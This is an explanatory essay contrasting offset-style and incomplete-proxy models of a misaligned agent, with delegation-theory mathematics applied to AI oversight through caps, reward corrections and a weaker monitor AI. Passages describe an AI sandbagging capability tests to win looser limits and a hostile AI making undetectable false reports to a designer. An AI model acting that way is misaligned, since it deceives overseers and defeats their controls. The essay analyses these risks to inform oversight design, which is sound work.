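# Incomplete proxy objectives and shifted ideal points: two models of a misaligned agent

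## Two ways an agent's objective can differ from its principal's

When a person or organisation delegates a decision, economists call the party handing it over the principal and the party taking it on the agent. The agent may be an employee, a contractor or an AI system, and may make the decision outright or only advise on it. Principals delegate mostly because agents know more. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) point out in *Relational Delegation* that the owners of a large firm hold the legal right to allocate capital, while division managers know which investments are likely to pay. But the agent may not want what the principal wants. Theorists commonly model this misalignment in two ways.

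In one model, the agent wants the same thing as the principal, but a fixed amount more or less of it. In the other, the agent pursues a simplified objective that omits something the principal values. The two models imply very different outcomes for the principal as the agent becomes more capable.

### Two heating managers

Suppose the owner of an office building (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) to run the heating. The action is the temperature the manager sets. The best action changes from day to day with the weather and the number of people at their desks. These facts, which the manager knows and the owner does not, make up the state. An objective is what a decision-maker tries to maximize, and an ideal point is the action or outcome that someone likes best in a given state. If the owner, knowing all the facts about a particular Tuesday, would choose 20 °C, then 20 °C is the owner's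 ideal point for that day.

One candidate for the job likes the building one degree warmer than the owner does. When the owner's ideal point is 20 °C, the candidate's is 21 °C, and when the owner's rises to 22 °C, the candidate's rises to 23 °C. The distance between their ideal points is the offset, *b*, which here is one degree. Economists usually call it the bias, but they also use that word more loosely. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026), for example, applies it to any divergence between the agent's objective and the principal's.

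A novice manager with this taste for warmth runs the building too hot on average, and also erratically, because novices misjudge the weather and the boiler. Experience removes the erratic errors but leaves the extra degree, so an expert hits 21 °C whenever the owner would want 20 °C. Giving the manager full discretion, which means leaving the agent free to take any action, also poses little threat. The manager still stops at 21 °C, because 25 °C would be too hot for the manager as well. If the extra degree bothers the owner, a cap (an upper limit on the setting) will reduce it on the days when the manager would go highest.

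The other candidate has no preference about temperature. The owner pays this manager a bonus that depends only on the energy bill, but the owner values two attributes, a comfortable building and a low bill. The bonus formula is a proxy, the objective that the agent optimises in place of the principal's own. Comfort is an omitted attribute because the owner values it but it is not in the proxy. The budget is the resource limit that forces trade-offs between attributes. In this example, with the boiler and walls fixed and no waste left to cut, the owner cannot have both a warmer building in January and a lower bill that month.

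At first the bonus helps the owner. The manager turns off the radiators in an empty storeroom and repairs a valve that had stuck open, which lowers the bill without making anyone colder. Once such savings run out, every further cut in the bill reduces comfort, and a manager with more skill and freedom can find more of these cuts. The manager lowers the temperature to 18 °C, then to 15 °C, then turns the boiler off for the winter, because nothing in the bonus gives a reason to stop sooner. Comfort stops falling only when it reaches its floor, the lowest level to which an attribute can fall, which for an unheated building is roughly the temperature outdoors. The damage therefore depends a good deal on where the floor lies, since staff in Lisbon can put on coats but pipes in Winnipeg will burst. Optimisation pressure is how far and how effectively an agent pushes its objective upward, and in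 this example increasing it helps the owner at first and then harms them.

Engineers who automate heating express the owner's trade-off between energy and comfort as a number. They give a controller a reward, a score it learns to maximize, that combines the two using weights. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) has a typical one (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning). The score subtracts power use multiplied by a weight ω, and the number of degrees each room is outside 20–26 °C multiplied by 1 − ω. When ω is 1, comfort drops out of the score and the controller is in the same position as the manager paid for a low bill.

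In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) used a simulated house in Brussels to measure how much the contents of the objective matter. They tried twelve weights on comfort, from 0.02 to 2, and found that the weight determined how much comfort a controller gave up to save energy. At the largest weight, the energy use of three algorithms differed by no more than 2%. Replacing the weighted penalty with a strict requirement to stay within the comfort bounds changed energy use by 7 to 33%.

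When designers leave an attribute out of the reward, something else has to protect it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller whose reward depends only on how far the room is from 22 °C. The reward does not include air quality, so a separate rule overrides the controller whenever its action would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. In the terms above, air quality is an omitted attribute, and the rule raises the lowest level to which it can fall.

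A proxy can also include every attribute but weight some of them badly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes this case from a "subset proxy", which leaves attributes out. The bill-only bonus is a subset proxy. A controller has a weak reason to heat the building if its objective gives comfort a small weight, and no reason if the objective leaves comfort out.

### Bounded cost or growing cost

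The two models differ in whether the principal's loss from misalignment is bounded, so that sensible limits can manage it, or grows with the agent's ability. If AI systems resemble the manager who likes warmth, a more capable system is a better one to employ, and the principal can treat its offset as a limited loss accepted in return for its work. If they resemble the manager paid for a low bill, the kind of improvement that helped last year may do damage this year, even if the system's goal hasn't changed.

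Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) observe in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that researchers typically look for more effective optimisation and assume, often without saying so, that it will produce more value for the principal. That assumption is safe when the specified objective is complete. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes how, when it is not, a model can get better at earning its reward without getting better at the intended task, and more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the two. This can happen without the model deceiving anyone.

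### Where the two models come from

The offset model comes from the economics of delegation. In *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) trace that field to Bengt Holmström's doctoral dissertation from the late 1970s and an article that followed in 1984. Holmström considered a principal who cannot use payments to steer the agent and instead fixes a set of permitted actions, from which the better-informed agent chooses. The more closely their preferences agree, the more discretion the principal should allow.

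A related theory developed from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the informed party only sends a message and the other party decides what to do. The informed party ends up reporting a range that contains the state, but not where in that range the state lies. As Alonso and Matouschek explain, the two theories differ in whether the principal can commit in advance to a rule for acting on the agent's information. The principal can do so in delegation models but not in models that follow Crawford and Sobel.

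Both lines of work came to rely on a constant offset, with each party's penalty rising with the square of the distance from its ideal point. Economists used the constant offset partly for convenience and partly because managers tend towards empire building, investing more than their owners would like, which a positive *b* represents simply. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, later worked out the best permitted set for a much wider range of cases. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (September 2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, used the same offset and squared penalty to describe an AI agent.

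The missing-attribute model has its roots in the study of performance pay. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of an article from 1975, collected cases in which organisations got exactly the behaviour they paid for. One insurance company tried to reward accuracy in paying surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, and those who received too much generally kept quiet, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr put part of the blame on managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned the problem into a formal theory of how pay directs an agent's attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. (Holmstrom is the same economist who began the work on delegation.)

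The idea circulated informally in computer science before anyone proved much about it. Neth quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that a system optimising only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In a paper that first appeared in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave conditions under which pursuing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves the principal arbitrarily badly off. Their paper cites Kerr and the economics of incomplete contracts as forerunners but none of the delegation literature, although that literature is also about a principal and an agent with different objectives.

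### Shortfall and harm

The two literatures also tend to measure damage from different places, which makes their conclusions easy to misread side by side. Shortfall is how much worse the outcome is than the best feasible one. Harm is how much worse the outcome is than the starting point. With *U* for value to the principal:

shortfall = *U*(best feasible outcome) − *U*(actual outcome)

harm = *U*(starting point) − *U*(actual outcome)

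Neth calls shortfall "ideal proxy loss" and harm "actual proxy loss", and defines both for an agent that has fully maximised its proxy. Shortfall is never smaller than harm, because the starting point is itself feasible and the best feasible outcome is therefore at least as good. Harm can be negative, which means the principal has gained.

Suppose that before hiring the manager who likes warmth, the owner left the thermostat at a fixed setting that missed the right temperature by two degrees on average. The manager, an expert, misses by one degree. The shortfall is one degree, since an equally skilled manager with no offset would do that much better, but the owner is still better off than before, so the harm is minus one degree.

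An omission can have the same pattern, as a small example from Neth's paper shows. Let the principal value two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and let total value be *x* + *y*. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so that each extra unit of an attribute uses up more resources than the last. The best feasible point has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent whose proxy is *x* alone pushes *x* up to about 4.25 and lets *y* fall to zero, for a total of 4.25. The shortfall is about 2.4 wherever the agent began. The harm is another matter:

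| Starting point | Value at the start | Value after the agent maximises *x* | Shortfall | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3, *y* = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| *x* = 2, *y* = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |

In the lower row, the agent destroys all the beauty, but the principal still ends up slightly better off because the starting point was poor.

A principal should look at harm when deciding whether to use an agent or leave things as they are, and at shortfall when deciding whether to pay for a more complete objective. Neth's rule is that finding and pursuing the true objective is worth the expense when the expense is no greater than the shortfall.

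Economists who study delegation often use the first best as their benchmark, which Hajiaghayi and Shin describe as what the principal would pick after seeing the value of every option. The gap between the first best and the actual outcome is a shortfall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the principal's position with the initial state, so the losses they describe are harms. Because shortfall is at least as large as harm, a limit on shortfall also limits harm, and if harm is unbounded, shortfall is too. But even a large shortfall is not evidence that the agent has made the principal worse off than in the initial state.

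## The shifted ideal point in delegation theory

The manager who likes the building one degree too warm is a case of a model that economists have studied since the early 1980s. Write *s* for the state and *a* for the action. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The payoffs are

principal: −(*a* − *s*)²

agent: −(*a* − *s* − *b*)²

The principal's ideal point is the state *s*, and the agent's is *s* + *b*, where *b* is positive, so the agent always wants a higher action than the principal does. Each loses the square of the distance between the action *a* and their own ideal point. The principal knows *b*, but only the agent observes *s*. A principal who knew *s* could choose *a* = *s* and lose nothing, so the principal's average loss is the shortfall from that outcome.

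Suppose the owner's ideal temperature on a given day is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 25 °C. Then *s* = 0 stands for 15 °C, *s* = 1 stands for 25 °C, and the manager's extra degree is *b* = 0.1. The owner suffers a loss of 0.01 when the temperature is one degree off every day.

### A fixed action, full discretion and a cap

An owner who ignores the manager does best to pick the middle of the range, *a* = 1/2, or 20 °C. The average squared error is then the variance of the state, 1/12, or about 0.083. Being off by 2.9 °C every day would give the same average squared error.

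Under full discretion the agent chooses *s* + *b*, and the principal loses *b*² in every state. This beats the fixed action when *b*² is below 1/12, or when the offset is below about 0.289, which is the standard deviation of the state. The principal should therefore delegate when the agent's offset is smaller than the typical error the principal would make alone. With an offset of one degree, the principal's expected loss is 0.010 under full discretion and 0.083 under the fixed action. Relative to the fixed setting, the harm from full discretion is −0.073.

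The same algebra applies to an agent who is still learning the job. The agent chooses its best estimate of the state plus *b*. If that estimate has an average squared error of *v*, the principal's average loss is *v* + *b*². Better information lowers *v* without changing *b*², so the principal's loss falls by as much as *v* does.

A cap improves on full discretion. Suppose the principal lets the agent take any action up to *c*. In states below *c* − *b*, the agent still chooses *s* + *b* and the principal still loses *b*². In higher states the agent stops at *c*, and the loss is (*c* − *s*)². Averaging over all the states gives

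loss = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

Lowering the cap a little helps the principal in states where the agent overshoots, and hurts in states near 1, where the principal would also want to go above *c*. The two effects balance when (1 − *c*)² = *b*², so the best cap is 1 − *b*. Putting that value into the formula gives

loss = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, for *b* up to 1/2

With *b* = 0.1, the cap is 24 °C. It restrains the manager on the warmest fifth of days and reduces the loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087, which is barely enough to justify having a rule. With *b* = 0.3, the manager wants three extra degrees and the cap is 22 °C. It restrains the manager on 60% of days and reduces the loss from 0.090 to 0.054. For this manager, a fixed setting is better than full discretion, but discretion under a cap is clearly better than either. At *b* = 1/2, the cap is 1/2 and the agent wants at least that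 much in every state, so the agent always chooses the cap and the principal's loss is 1/12, the same as with a fixed action.

According to Alonso and Matouschek, Holmström, whose work on the subject includes *On The Theory of Delegation*, proved that a best permitted set exists but did not work out what it was. In 1991, Melumad and Shibano showed that when all states are equally likely, a cap is the best of the rules that lead to a definite action. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, then showed that rules involving lotteries over actions do no better.

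Their argument explains why the principal leaves the agent alone below the cap. Suppose the principal tries to take back part of the offset, so that in every state *s* from 0 to some level *t* the average action is *s* + *b* − *δ* instead of *s* + *b*. The principal gains (2*b* − *δ*)*δt*. But the agent can then do better by overstating the state, so the rule has to make high reports less attractive. Without money, it can do that only by making the resulting action uncertain, and the principal loses at least (2 − *t*)*δt* from the uncertainty. When *b* is at most 1/2, the loss always exceeds the gain. With *b* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.02 and *t* = 0.5, the principal gains 0.0018 and loses at least 0.015.

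Allowing payments makes little difference when the offset is small. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, calculated what a principal would have to pay to make the agent want exactly what the principal wants. The average cost is *b*, so at *b* = 0.1 the principal would spend 0.1 to remove a loss of 0.01. They found that if the principal can commit to both payments and decisions, the best contract pays the agent only in the lowest states, lets the agent choose freely in the middle ones and keeps the cap at 1 − *b*. At *b* = 0.1 the total loss, including payments, is 0.0085, compared with 0.0087 for the cap alone. The calculation would change if rewarding the agent cost the principal nothing.

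When some states are likelier than others, whether a cap is still optimal depends on the distribution. Alonso and Matouschek proved that it is if *F*(*s*) + *b f*(*s*) rises with *s* throughout, where *f* is the probability density of the state and *F* is the probability that the state is no higher than *s*. Most common distributions meet this condition when *b* is small. If the expression falls throughout, the principal should impose a fixed action. One of their examples is an exponential distribution cut off at 1, in which low states are the most likely. A cap is best while *b* is no larger than the distribution's scale parameter, and a fixed action is best once *b* exceeds it. Their later *Optimal delegation* similarly found that, for more general preferences, the best set of permitted actions is a single unbroken range when the two parties are sufficiently aligned.

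### Keeping the decision and asking for advice

The owner could also keep control of the thermostat and ask the manager what the right temperature is. Economists call this kind of unverified advice cheap talk, because the agent's payoff doesn't depend directly on which message it sends, and the principal is free to ignore the message.

Fully honest reporting is unstable. If the owner believed every report, the manager would add a degree to each one. The owner, knowing this, would subtract a degree, and the manager would then have a reason to add two. The owner can still believe the vaguer kind of report that Crawford and Sobel described, which names only an interval. The owner then chooses the middle of that interval.

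In a state on the border between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two resulting actions, since otherwise an agent in a nearby state would misreport. In this model, that condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* = 0.1 and two messages, the lengths must differ by 0.4 and add up to 1, so they are 0.3 and 0.7. The manager in effect reports whether the right temperature is below or above 18 °C, and the owner sets 16.5 or 21.5 °C. When 18 °C is right for the owner, the manager wants 19 °C, which is 2.5 degrees from either setting. With three messages, the second interval would have to be 0.4 longer than the first, and the third 0.8 longer than the first. Those extra lengths alone add up to 1.2, more than the whole range, so this manager can credibly use at most two messages.

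In general, *N* messages are possible only if *b* is below 1/[2*N*(*N* − 1)]. Two messages therefore require an offset below 1/4, and three require one below 1/12. Krishna and Morgan express the principal's loss as the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, which works out as

loss = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from dividing the range into *N* equal parts. The second is the extra loss because the agent's offset forces the parts to be unequal. At *b* = 0.1 and *N* = 2, the total is about 0.031, about three times the loss under full discretion. This is also the most favourable case for advice, because there is always another equilibrium in which the principal ignores the agent.

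| Arrangement | Average loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action at 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Unverified advice, with as many messages as possible | 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | *b*² | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Cap at 1 − *b* | *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a principal should hand over control rather than ask for advice, unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform model, full discretion is better whenever informative advice is possible. With two or more messages, (*N*² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term of the formula alone is at least as large as *b*², and the first term adds to it. An owner who insists on making the final decision avoids the extra degree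 on average but gets cruder information, which does more harm than the extra degree would. Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

The manager doesn't gain from the owner's caution either. Under advice, the manager's loss equals the owner's loss plus *b*², or about 0.041 when *b* = 0.1. If the owner could trust the manager to tell the whole truth, the manager would lose only 0.010 and the owner would lose nothing, but the manager has no way to make a promise of honesty credible.

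More elaborate conversations help somewhat. Goltsman and colleagues let the two parties talk for several rounds, or send reports through a neutral mediator who passes on a deliberately noisy recommendation. They proved that neither arrangement can bring the principal's loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3 as long as the principal remains free to disregard the recommendation. This bound exceeds *b*², the loss from full discretion, for any offset below 1/4, so Dessein's ranking holds there against every kind of non-binding advice. Above 1/4 the ranking can reverse. At *b* = 0.3, the best mediated advice loses 0.070 and full discretion loses 0.090. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a similar reversal, for some range of offsets, when a junior official's advice reaches a minister through a senior official with the opposite bias. Neither reversal extends to the cap, which loses only 0.054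 at *b* = 0.3 and does at least as well as mediated advice at every offset up to 1/2.

A more serious qualification is that the agent may choose what to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied this problem in a setting where the expert's ideal action and the decision-maker's are only partly aligned. An expert with full control investigates only what is best for the expert. If the expert has to persuade the decision-maker instead, the decision-maker is sceptical of advice based on that kind of research. Under some conditions, the expert responds by gathering information that is equally useful to both, and communication then outperforms delegation. This problem can't arise with a constant, known offset, because subtracting *b* from the agent's ideal point gives the principal's.

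The results for discretion and caps all assume that the principal will not overrule the agent's choice. When the manager sets 19 °C, the owner can infer that 18 °C was right and would gain by turning the dial down. A manager who expects this will set a higher temperature, and the arrangement turns into cheap talk. Alonso and Matouschek treated the problem as a repeated game, in which a principal who overrules one agent can get only cheap talk from all later agents. At *b* = 0.1, an owner who overrules the manager gains at most 0.010 once and loses about 0.022 in every later period. An owner who values the next period at least a third as much as the present one will therefore keep to the cap. If the principal is too impatient for that, the best available arrangement is a short menu of permitted actions.

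### Why the loss stays bounded

Part of the reason lies with the principal rather than the agent's preferences. A principal who can impose *a* = 1/2 loses 1/12 on average whatever the offset is, and so never has to accept a larger average loss. Under the best cap, the loss rises with *b* and reaches this limit at *b* = 1/2. Under full discretion, the loss has no limit, and with an offset of 1 the principal loses 1 in every state, twelve times the average loss from the fixed action.

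The value 1/12 depends on the range of the states. If the owner's ideal temperature varied over a range twice as wide, the loss from a fixed setting would be four times as large. It is also an average, and on the most extreme days a fixed setting of 20 °C is off by five degrees, which gives a loss of 1/4. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who has no idea which states are likely and wants to limit the loss in the worst one. Among rules without lotteries, the lowest worst-case loss is *b*² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Adding a cap does not lower it further, because the loss in low states is still *b*². Randomising over permitted sets helps, but not by much when the offset is small. At *b* = 0.3 it lowers the worst-case loss from 0.090 to about 0.081, and at *b* = 0.1 the improvement is less than a thousandth of the loss.

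The rest of the explanation is a set of assumptions about the agent, the first being that its ideal point is finite. The manager who likes warmth stops at *s* + *b*, even with a bigger boiler. Under full discretion, an agent whose payoff always rises with *a* would instead push the action as high as the equipment allows, and the principal's loss would grow with the square of the distance from the principal's ideal point. A cap would limit that loss, but the agent would choose the cap in every state, so the principal would gain nothing from delegating. The principal could do no better than set the cap at 1/2 and accept a loss of 1/12.

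The agent's ideal point also moves one for one with the principal's, which makes the agent's knowledge useful. Suppose the agent's ideal point were 1 − *s*, so that the manager wanted a cool building on the days when the owner wanted a warm one. The two would want the same temperature on average, but under full discretion the principal would lose 1/3, four times the loss from the fixed action. If this agent knew nothing about the state, it would choose 1/2 and the principal would lose 1/12, but the loss would rise towards 1/3 as the agent's information improved. The formula *v* + *b*², in which better information always helps, depends on the agent wanting higher actions when the principal does, and to the same degree.

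Because the two ideal points move one for one, the offset between them is the same in every state, including rare ones. The principal's loss in the worst state therefore equals the average loss, and an owner who has measured the offset on ordinary days knows what it will be in a freak cold spell. If the offset varies, a small average offset does not guarantee a small loss. An agent who agrees with the principal in 99% of states and wants an action 5 units too high in the remaining 1% has an average offset of only 0.05. A constant offset of 0.05 would produce a loss of 0.0025, but this agent produces an average loss of 0.25, a hundred times as much. Economists have extended the model to offsets that vary with the state, and Alonso and Matouschek analysed this case for any continuous pattern of variation. Other extensions cover decisions with several dimensions, where the offset has a direction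 as well as a size.

Finally, the principal knows *b*, and needs to know it to set the cap. A principal who believes the offset is 0.3 when it is 0.1 will set a cap of 0.7 instead of the correct 0.9 and lose 0.015, which is more than the principal would lose with no cap. For the AI agents that Bergemann and colleagues describe with the same payoffs, the designer may not even know whether the offset is positive or negative.

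## The shifted ideal point applied to AI

An owner can learn within a season how warm a new heating manager likes the building, and can set a cap to match. A company that trains an AI system knows less about the system's preferences, because they emerge from training and nobody chooses them directly. Bergemann and colleagues therefore keep the payoffs of the delegation model but treat the offset *b* as a random quantity that the designer has only beliefs about.

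They give several reasons for keeping the squared penalties. The formulas stay simple enough to solve exactly. The setting captures the idea that an action should suit the facts, as a treatment should suit the disease or a patch should suit the software flaw, and it penalizes large errors more than small ones. It also separates what an AI can do from what it knows. They call the setting "certainly oversimplified" and hope the intuitions it builds will lead to more serious empirical work. A cap in their model can stand for a limit on an AI agent's spending, use of software tools or authority to act.

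### The best cap for an unknown offset

Under full discretion, the designer's expected loss is the average of *b*² over the offsets the AI might have. Writing *b̄* for the mean offset and σ² for its variance,

loss under full discretion = *b̄*² + σ²

An AI whose offset averages zero can therefore still be a poor choice. If its offset is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, the loss is 0.09, slightly more than the 0.083 from a fixed action.

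To find the best cap, suppose first that *b* is known and positive. Raising the cap *c* slightly changes the loss at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)². When *b* is unknown, the designer averages this rate over the possible offsets and sets the result to zero, which gives

best cap = 1 − √(*b̄*² + σ²)

Writing *m* for *b̄*² + σ², and E[*b*³] for the average of the cubed offset, the loss under this cap is

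loss = *m* − (2/3)*m*^(3/2) − (2/3)E[*b*³]

Both formulas hold only if no possible offset is negative or larger than the cap. If the designer knows *b*, they reduce to the cap of 1 − *b* and the loss of *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ from the standard model.

Suppose the offset is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The mean is 0.2 and the variance 0.01, so *m* is 0.05 and the best cap is 0.776, or about 22.8 °C for the office building. The loss is about 0.033, compared with 0.050 under full discretion and 0.083 without the AI. A designer who knew the offset would set the cap at 0.9 for an offset of 0.1 and at 0.7 for an offset of 0.3, and the average loss would be 0.031. In this example, not knowing the offset adds only about 0.002 to the designer's loss.

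Asking the AI for its offset would not recover even that. The designer would want a tighter cap for an AI that reported a larger offset, so an AI with a large offset would report a small one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the condition above, a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permissions that depends on what the AI reports.

Tests of ability can do better than questions because a weak system can't pass them, though a capable one can fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. If more capable systems have smaller offsets, the designer wants to give them looser caps, so they have no reason to underperform, and the designer does as well as if they knew the AI's ability and offset. If offsets grow with ability, a capable system gains by posing as a weak one, and the best the designer can do is set one cap for all systems.

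If the designer knows that the offset is either *b* or −*b*, with *b* no larger than 1/2, not knowing which one adds nothing to the loss. The designer can forbid actions below *b* and above 1 − *b*. An AI with the positive offset would never choose an action below *b* anyway, and one with the negative offset would never choose one above 1 − *b*, so each limit restrains only the AI it is meant for. The loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, whether or not the designer knows the direction.

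A designer who has no probabilities, only an upper bound on the offset, can choose a rule as if the offset equaled that bound. In *Delegation without Priors*, He and colleagues show that if a rule has the lowest worst-case loss for an offset of exactly 0.3, for example, it also has the lowest worst-case loss when the offset could be anything up to 0.3, even if the offset varies with the state.

All of this assumes an AI that wants roughly what the principal wants. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the AI either shares the designer's aims exactly or wants the opposite, and the designer doesn't know which. In the paper's example, 40% of patients need a treatment, and the designer gains 1 for each correct treatment, loses 1 for each mistaken one, and gets zero for treating nobody. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks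 how it relates to the need for treatment. If the smaller group is exactly the patients who need it, an aligned AI reports this and the designer gets 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI can report instead that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This report also implies that 40% of all patients need treatment, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the larger group, and gets −0.6 per patient.

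Fudenberg and Liang's safeguard is to give the AI less information. If only 25% of patients need treatment, an attribute that singles out 1% of them lets the AI cause at most 1% to be treated by mistake. With a constant offset, however, giving more information to an AI with full discretion never makes the principal worse off.

### Alignment and interpretability

Interpretability usually means the study of how an AI system works internally. Bergemann and colleagues use the word to mean how sure the designer is about the offset, so interpretability is high when σ² is low. In their analysis, alignment is high when the mean offset *b̄* is low.

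The cap depends only on the sum *b̄*² + σ², so the average offset *b̄* and the offset's standard deviation σ are substitutes in setting it. The cap is 0.776 both for an AI whose offset is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 and for an AI with a known offset of 0.224. A developer who makes the results of training more predictable can accept a larger average offset without tightening the cap.

They also call the two complements in value, meaning that improving one makes improving the other worth more. The table gives the loss under the best cap for an AI whose offset is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the mean, and for an AI whose offset is certain to equal the mean.

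| Mean offset | Loss when the offset is uncertain | Loss when the offset is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0332 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0726 | 0.0747 |

The designer gains about 0.007 from being certain of the AI's offset when the mean offset is 0.1, but only 0.001 when it is 0.3. The gain is larger for a better-aligned AI because it gets a looser cap, so its offset determines more of what it does. Under full discretion, the gain would be 0.01 in every row.

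In the last row, the designer loses more when the offset is certain. If the offset might be 0.3 or 0.5, the cap limits the damage if it is 0.5, and the designer keeps most of the benefit if it is 0.3. Examining an AI can still help. The table compares training methods that produce different spreads of offsets, whereas a tool that revealed a particular system's offset would let the designer adjust the cap. A designer who learned whether the offset was 0.3 or 0.5 would lose 0.069 on average, less than either figure in that row.

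### Cancelling the offset with a reward

A cap limits what an offset can do, but a reward can remove the offset altogether. Paying a human manager to give up the extra degree costs more than the degree is worth. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewarding an AI costs the designer nothing, since a reward in training is only a number. Suppose the designer adds −2*ba* to the AI's payoff, a penalty that rises steadily with the action. Expanding the square gives

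−(*a* − *s* − *b*)² − 2*ba* = −(*a* − *s*)² − 2*bs* − *b*²

The last two terms do not contain *a*, so the AI's choice does not affect them, and it does best by choosing *a* = *s*. For the heating manager with *b* = 0.1, a constant penalty of 0.02 per degree removes the extra degree on every day of the year, which completely corrects the misalignment.

If the true offset is *b* but the designer estimates it as *b̂*, the AI behaves as if its offset were *b* − *b̂*. When the true offset is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best estimate is 0.2, which leaves an offset of 0.1 in one direction or the other. The loss is then 0.010, compared with 0.033 under the best cap. The reward removes the part of the loss due to the mean offset, *b̄*², but not the part due to the variance.

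A second AI might supply the missing estimate. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weaker AI that cannot do the task but can detect the stronger one's offset, perhaps by reading its reasoning. If this monitor may choose any reward, it steers the stronger AI to the monitor's own ideal point, and the principal's loss is the square of the monitor's offset. They also construct a menu of rewards that brings this loss to zero if the designer knows a bound on the monitor's offset. Each reward on the menu makes two extreme actions tempting to the stronger AI if, and only if, the monitor has misreported the stronger AI's offset. The monitor dislikes those actions too, so it reports truthfully. For a heating monitor with an offset of up to one degree, settings of 31 °C and 9 °C would be extreme enough.

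These repairs assume a great deal about the AI's objective. The penalty −2*ba* works because the AI's own payoff already makes its setting follow the state one for one, so the penalty only has to shift that setting in one direction. The penalty contains no information about the weather or the number of people at their desks. An AI whose payoff is simply *a*, by contrast, always wants a higher setting. A penalty of less than 1 per unit leaves it at the top of the range, a penalty of more than 1 sends it to the bottom, and a penalty of exactly 1 makes it indifferent. No penalty of this kind will make it choose 18 °C on the days that call for 18 °C.

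The designer must also know how much the AI cares about its ideal point. If its payoff is −*k*(*a* − *s* − *b*)², it responds to the penalty by choosing *s* + *b* − *b̂*/*k*, so a penalty calibrated for *k* = 1 removes only half the offset when *k* = 2. If the offset varies with the state, the penalty must vary too, so the designer needs to know the offset even in states that have never come up.

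Finally, the evaluator has to observe the action exactly, and the action has to include everything the principal cares about. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can depend only on what an evaluator can identify, and they compare a coarse measure to an incomplete contract. They justify speaking of an AI's preferences by saying that these may be only a compact description of coherent choices. The correction requires much more than coherence, since a controller that cares only about the energy bill is also coherent.

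### Delegating despite misalignment

A principal who can't measure or correct the offset still has to decide whether to use the AI. For that decision, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weighs the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the alignment of its values, and its "reach" (the acts and problems available to it).

One of their examples amounts to an unknown offset in a yes-or-no decision. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob knows more because he sees one value that is not in the box, but his payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, and she doesn't know which. If Bob shared her payoffs, delegating to him would be worth 2.33 to her, a gain of 0.33 from his information. His offset lowers this by about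 0.42, to 1.92, so Alice should decide for herself.

The agent's reach can reverse such a verdict. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice's expected payoff is 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9, so Alice would do better by delegating even if Bob kept a fee of 1. The offset model has no counterpart to this, because its principal can take any action the agent can and lacks only the knowledge of which to take. Greater reach can also count against delegation, since the agent's extra options may include worse ones.

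These are cases of context-specific delegation, in which the principal hands over a particular kind of problem and judges the results on average. Herrmann and colleagues contrast it with universal delegation, which means being willing to hand over any decision. Even when the two parties share values, universal delegation requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, meaning that if the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal must expect the same. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that the requirement is stricter when values may differ. If the principal would strictly prefer one act to another after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must prefer that act too.

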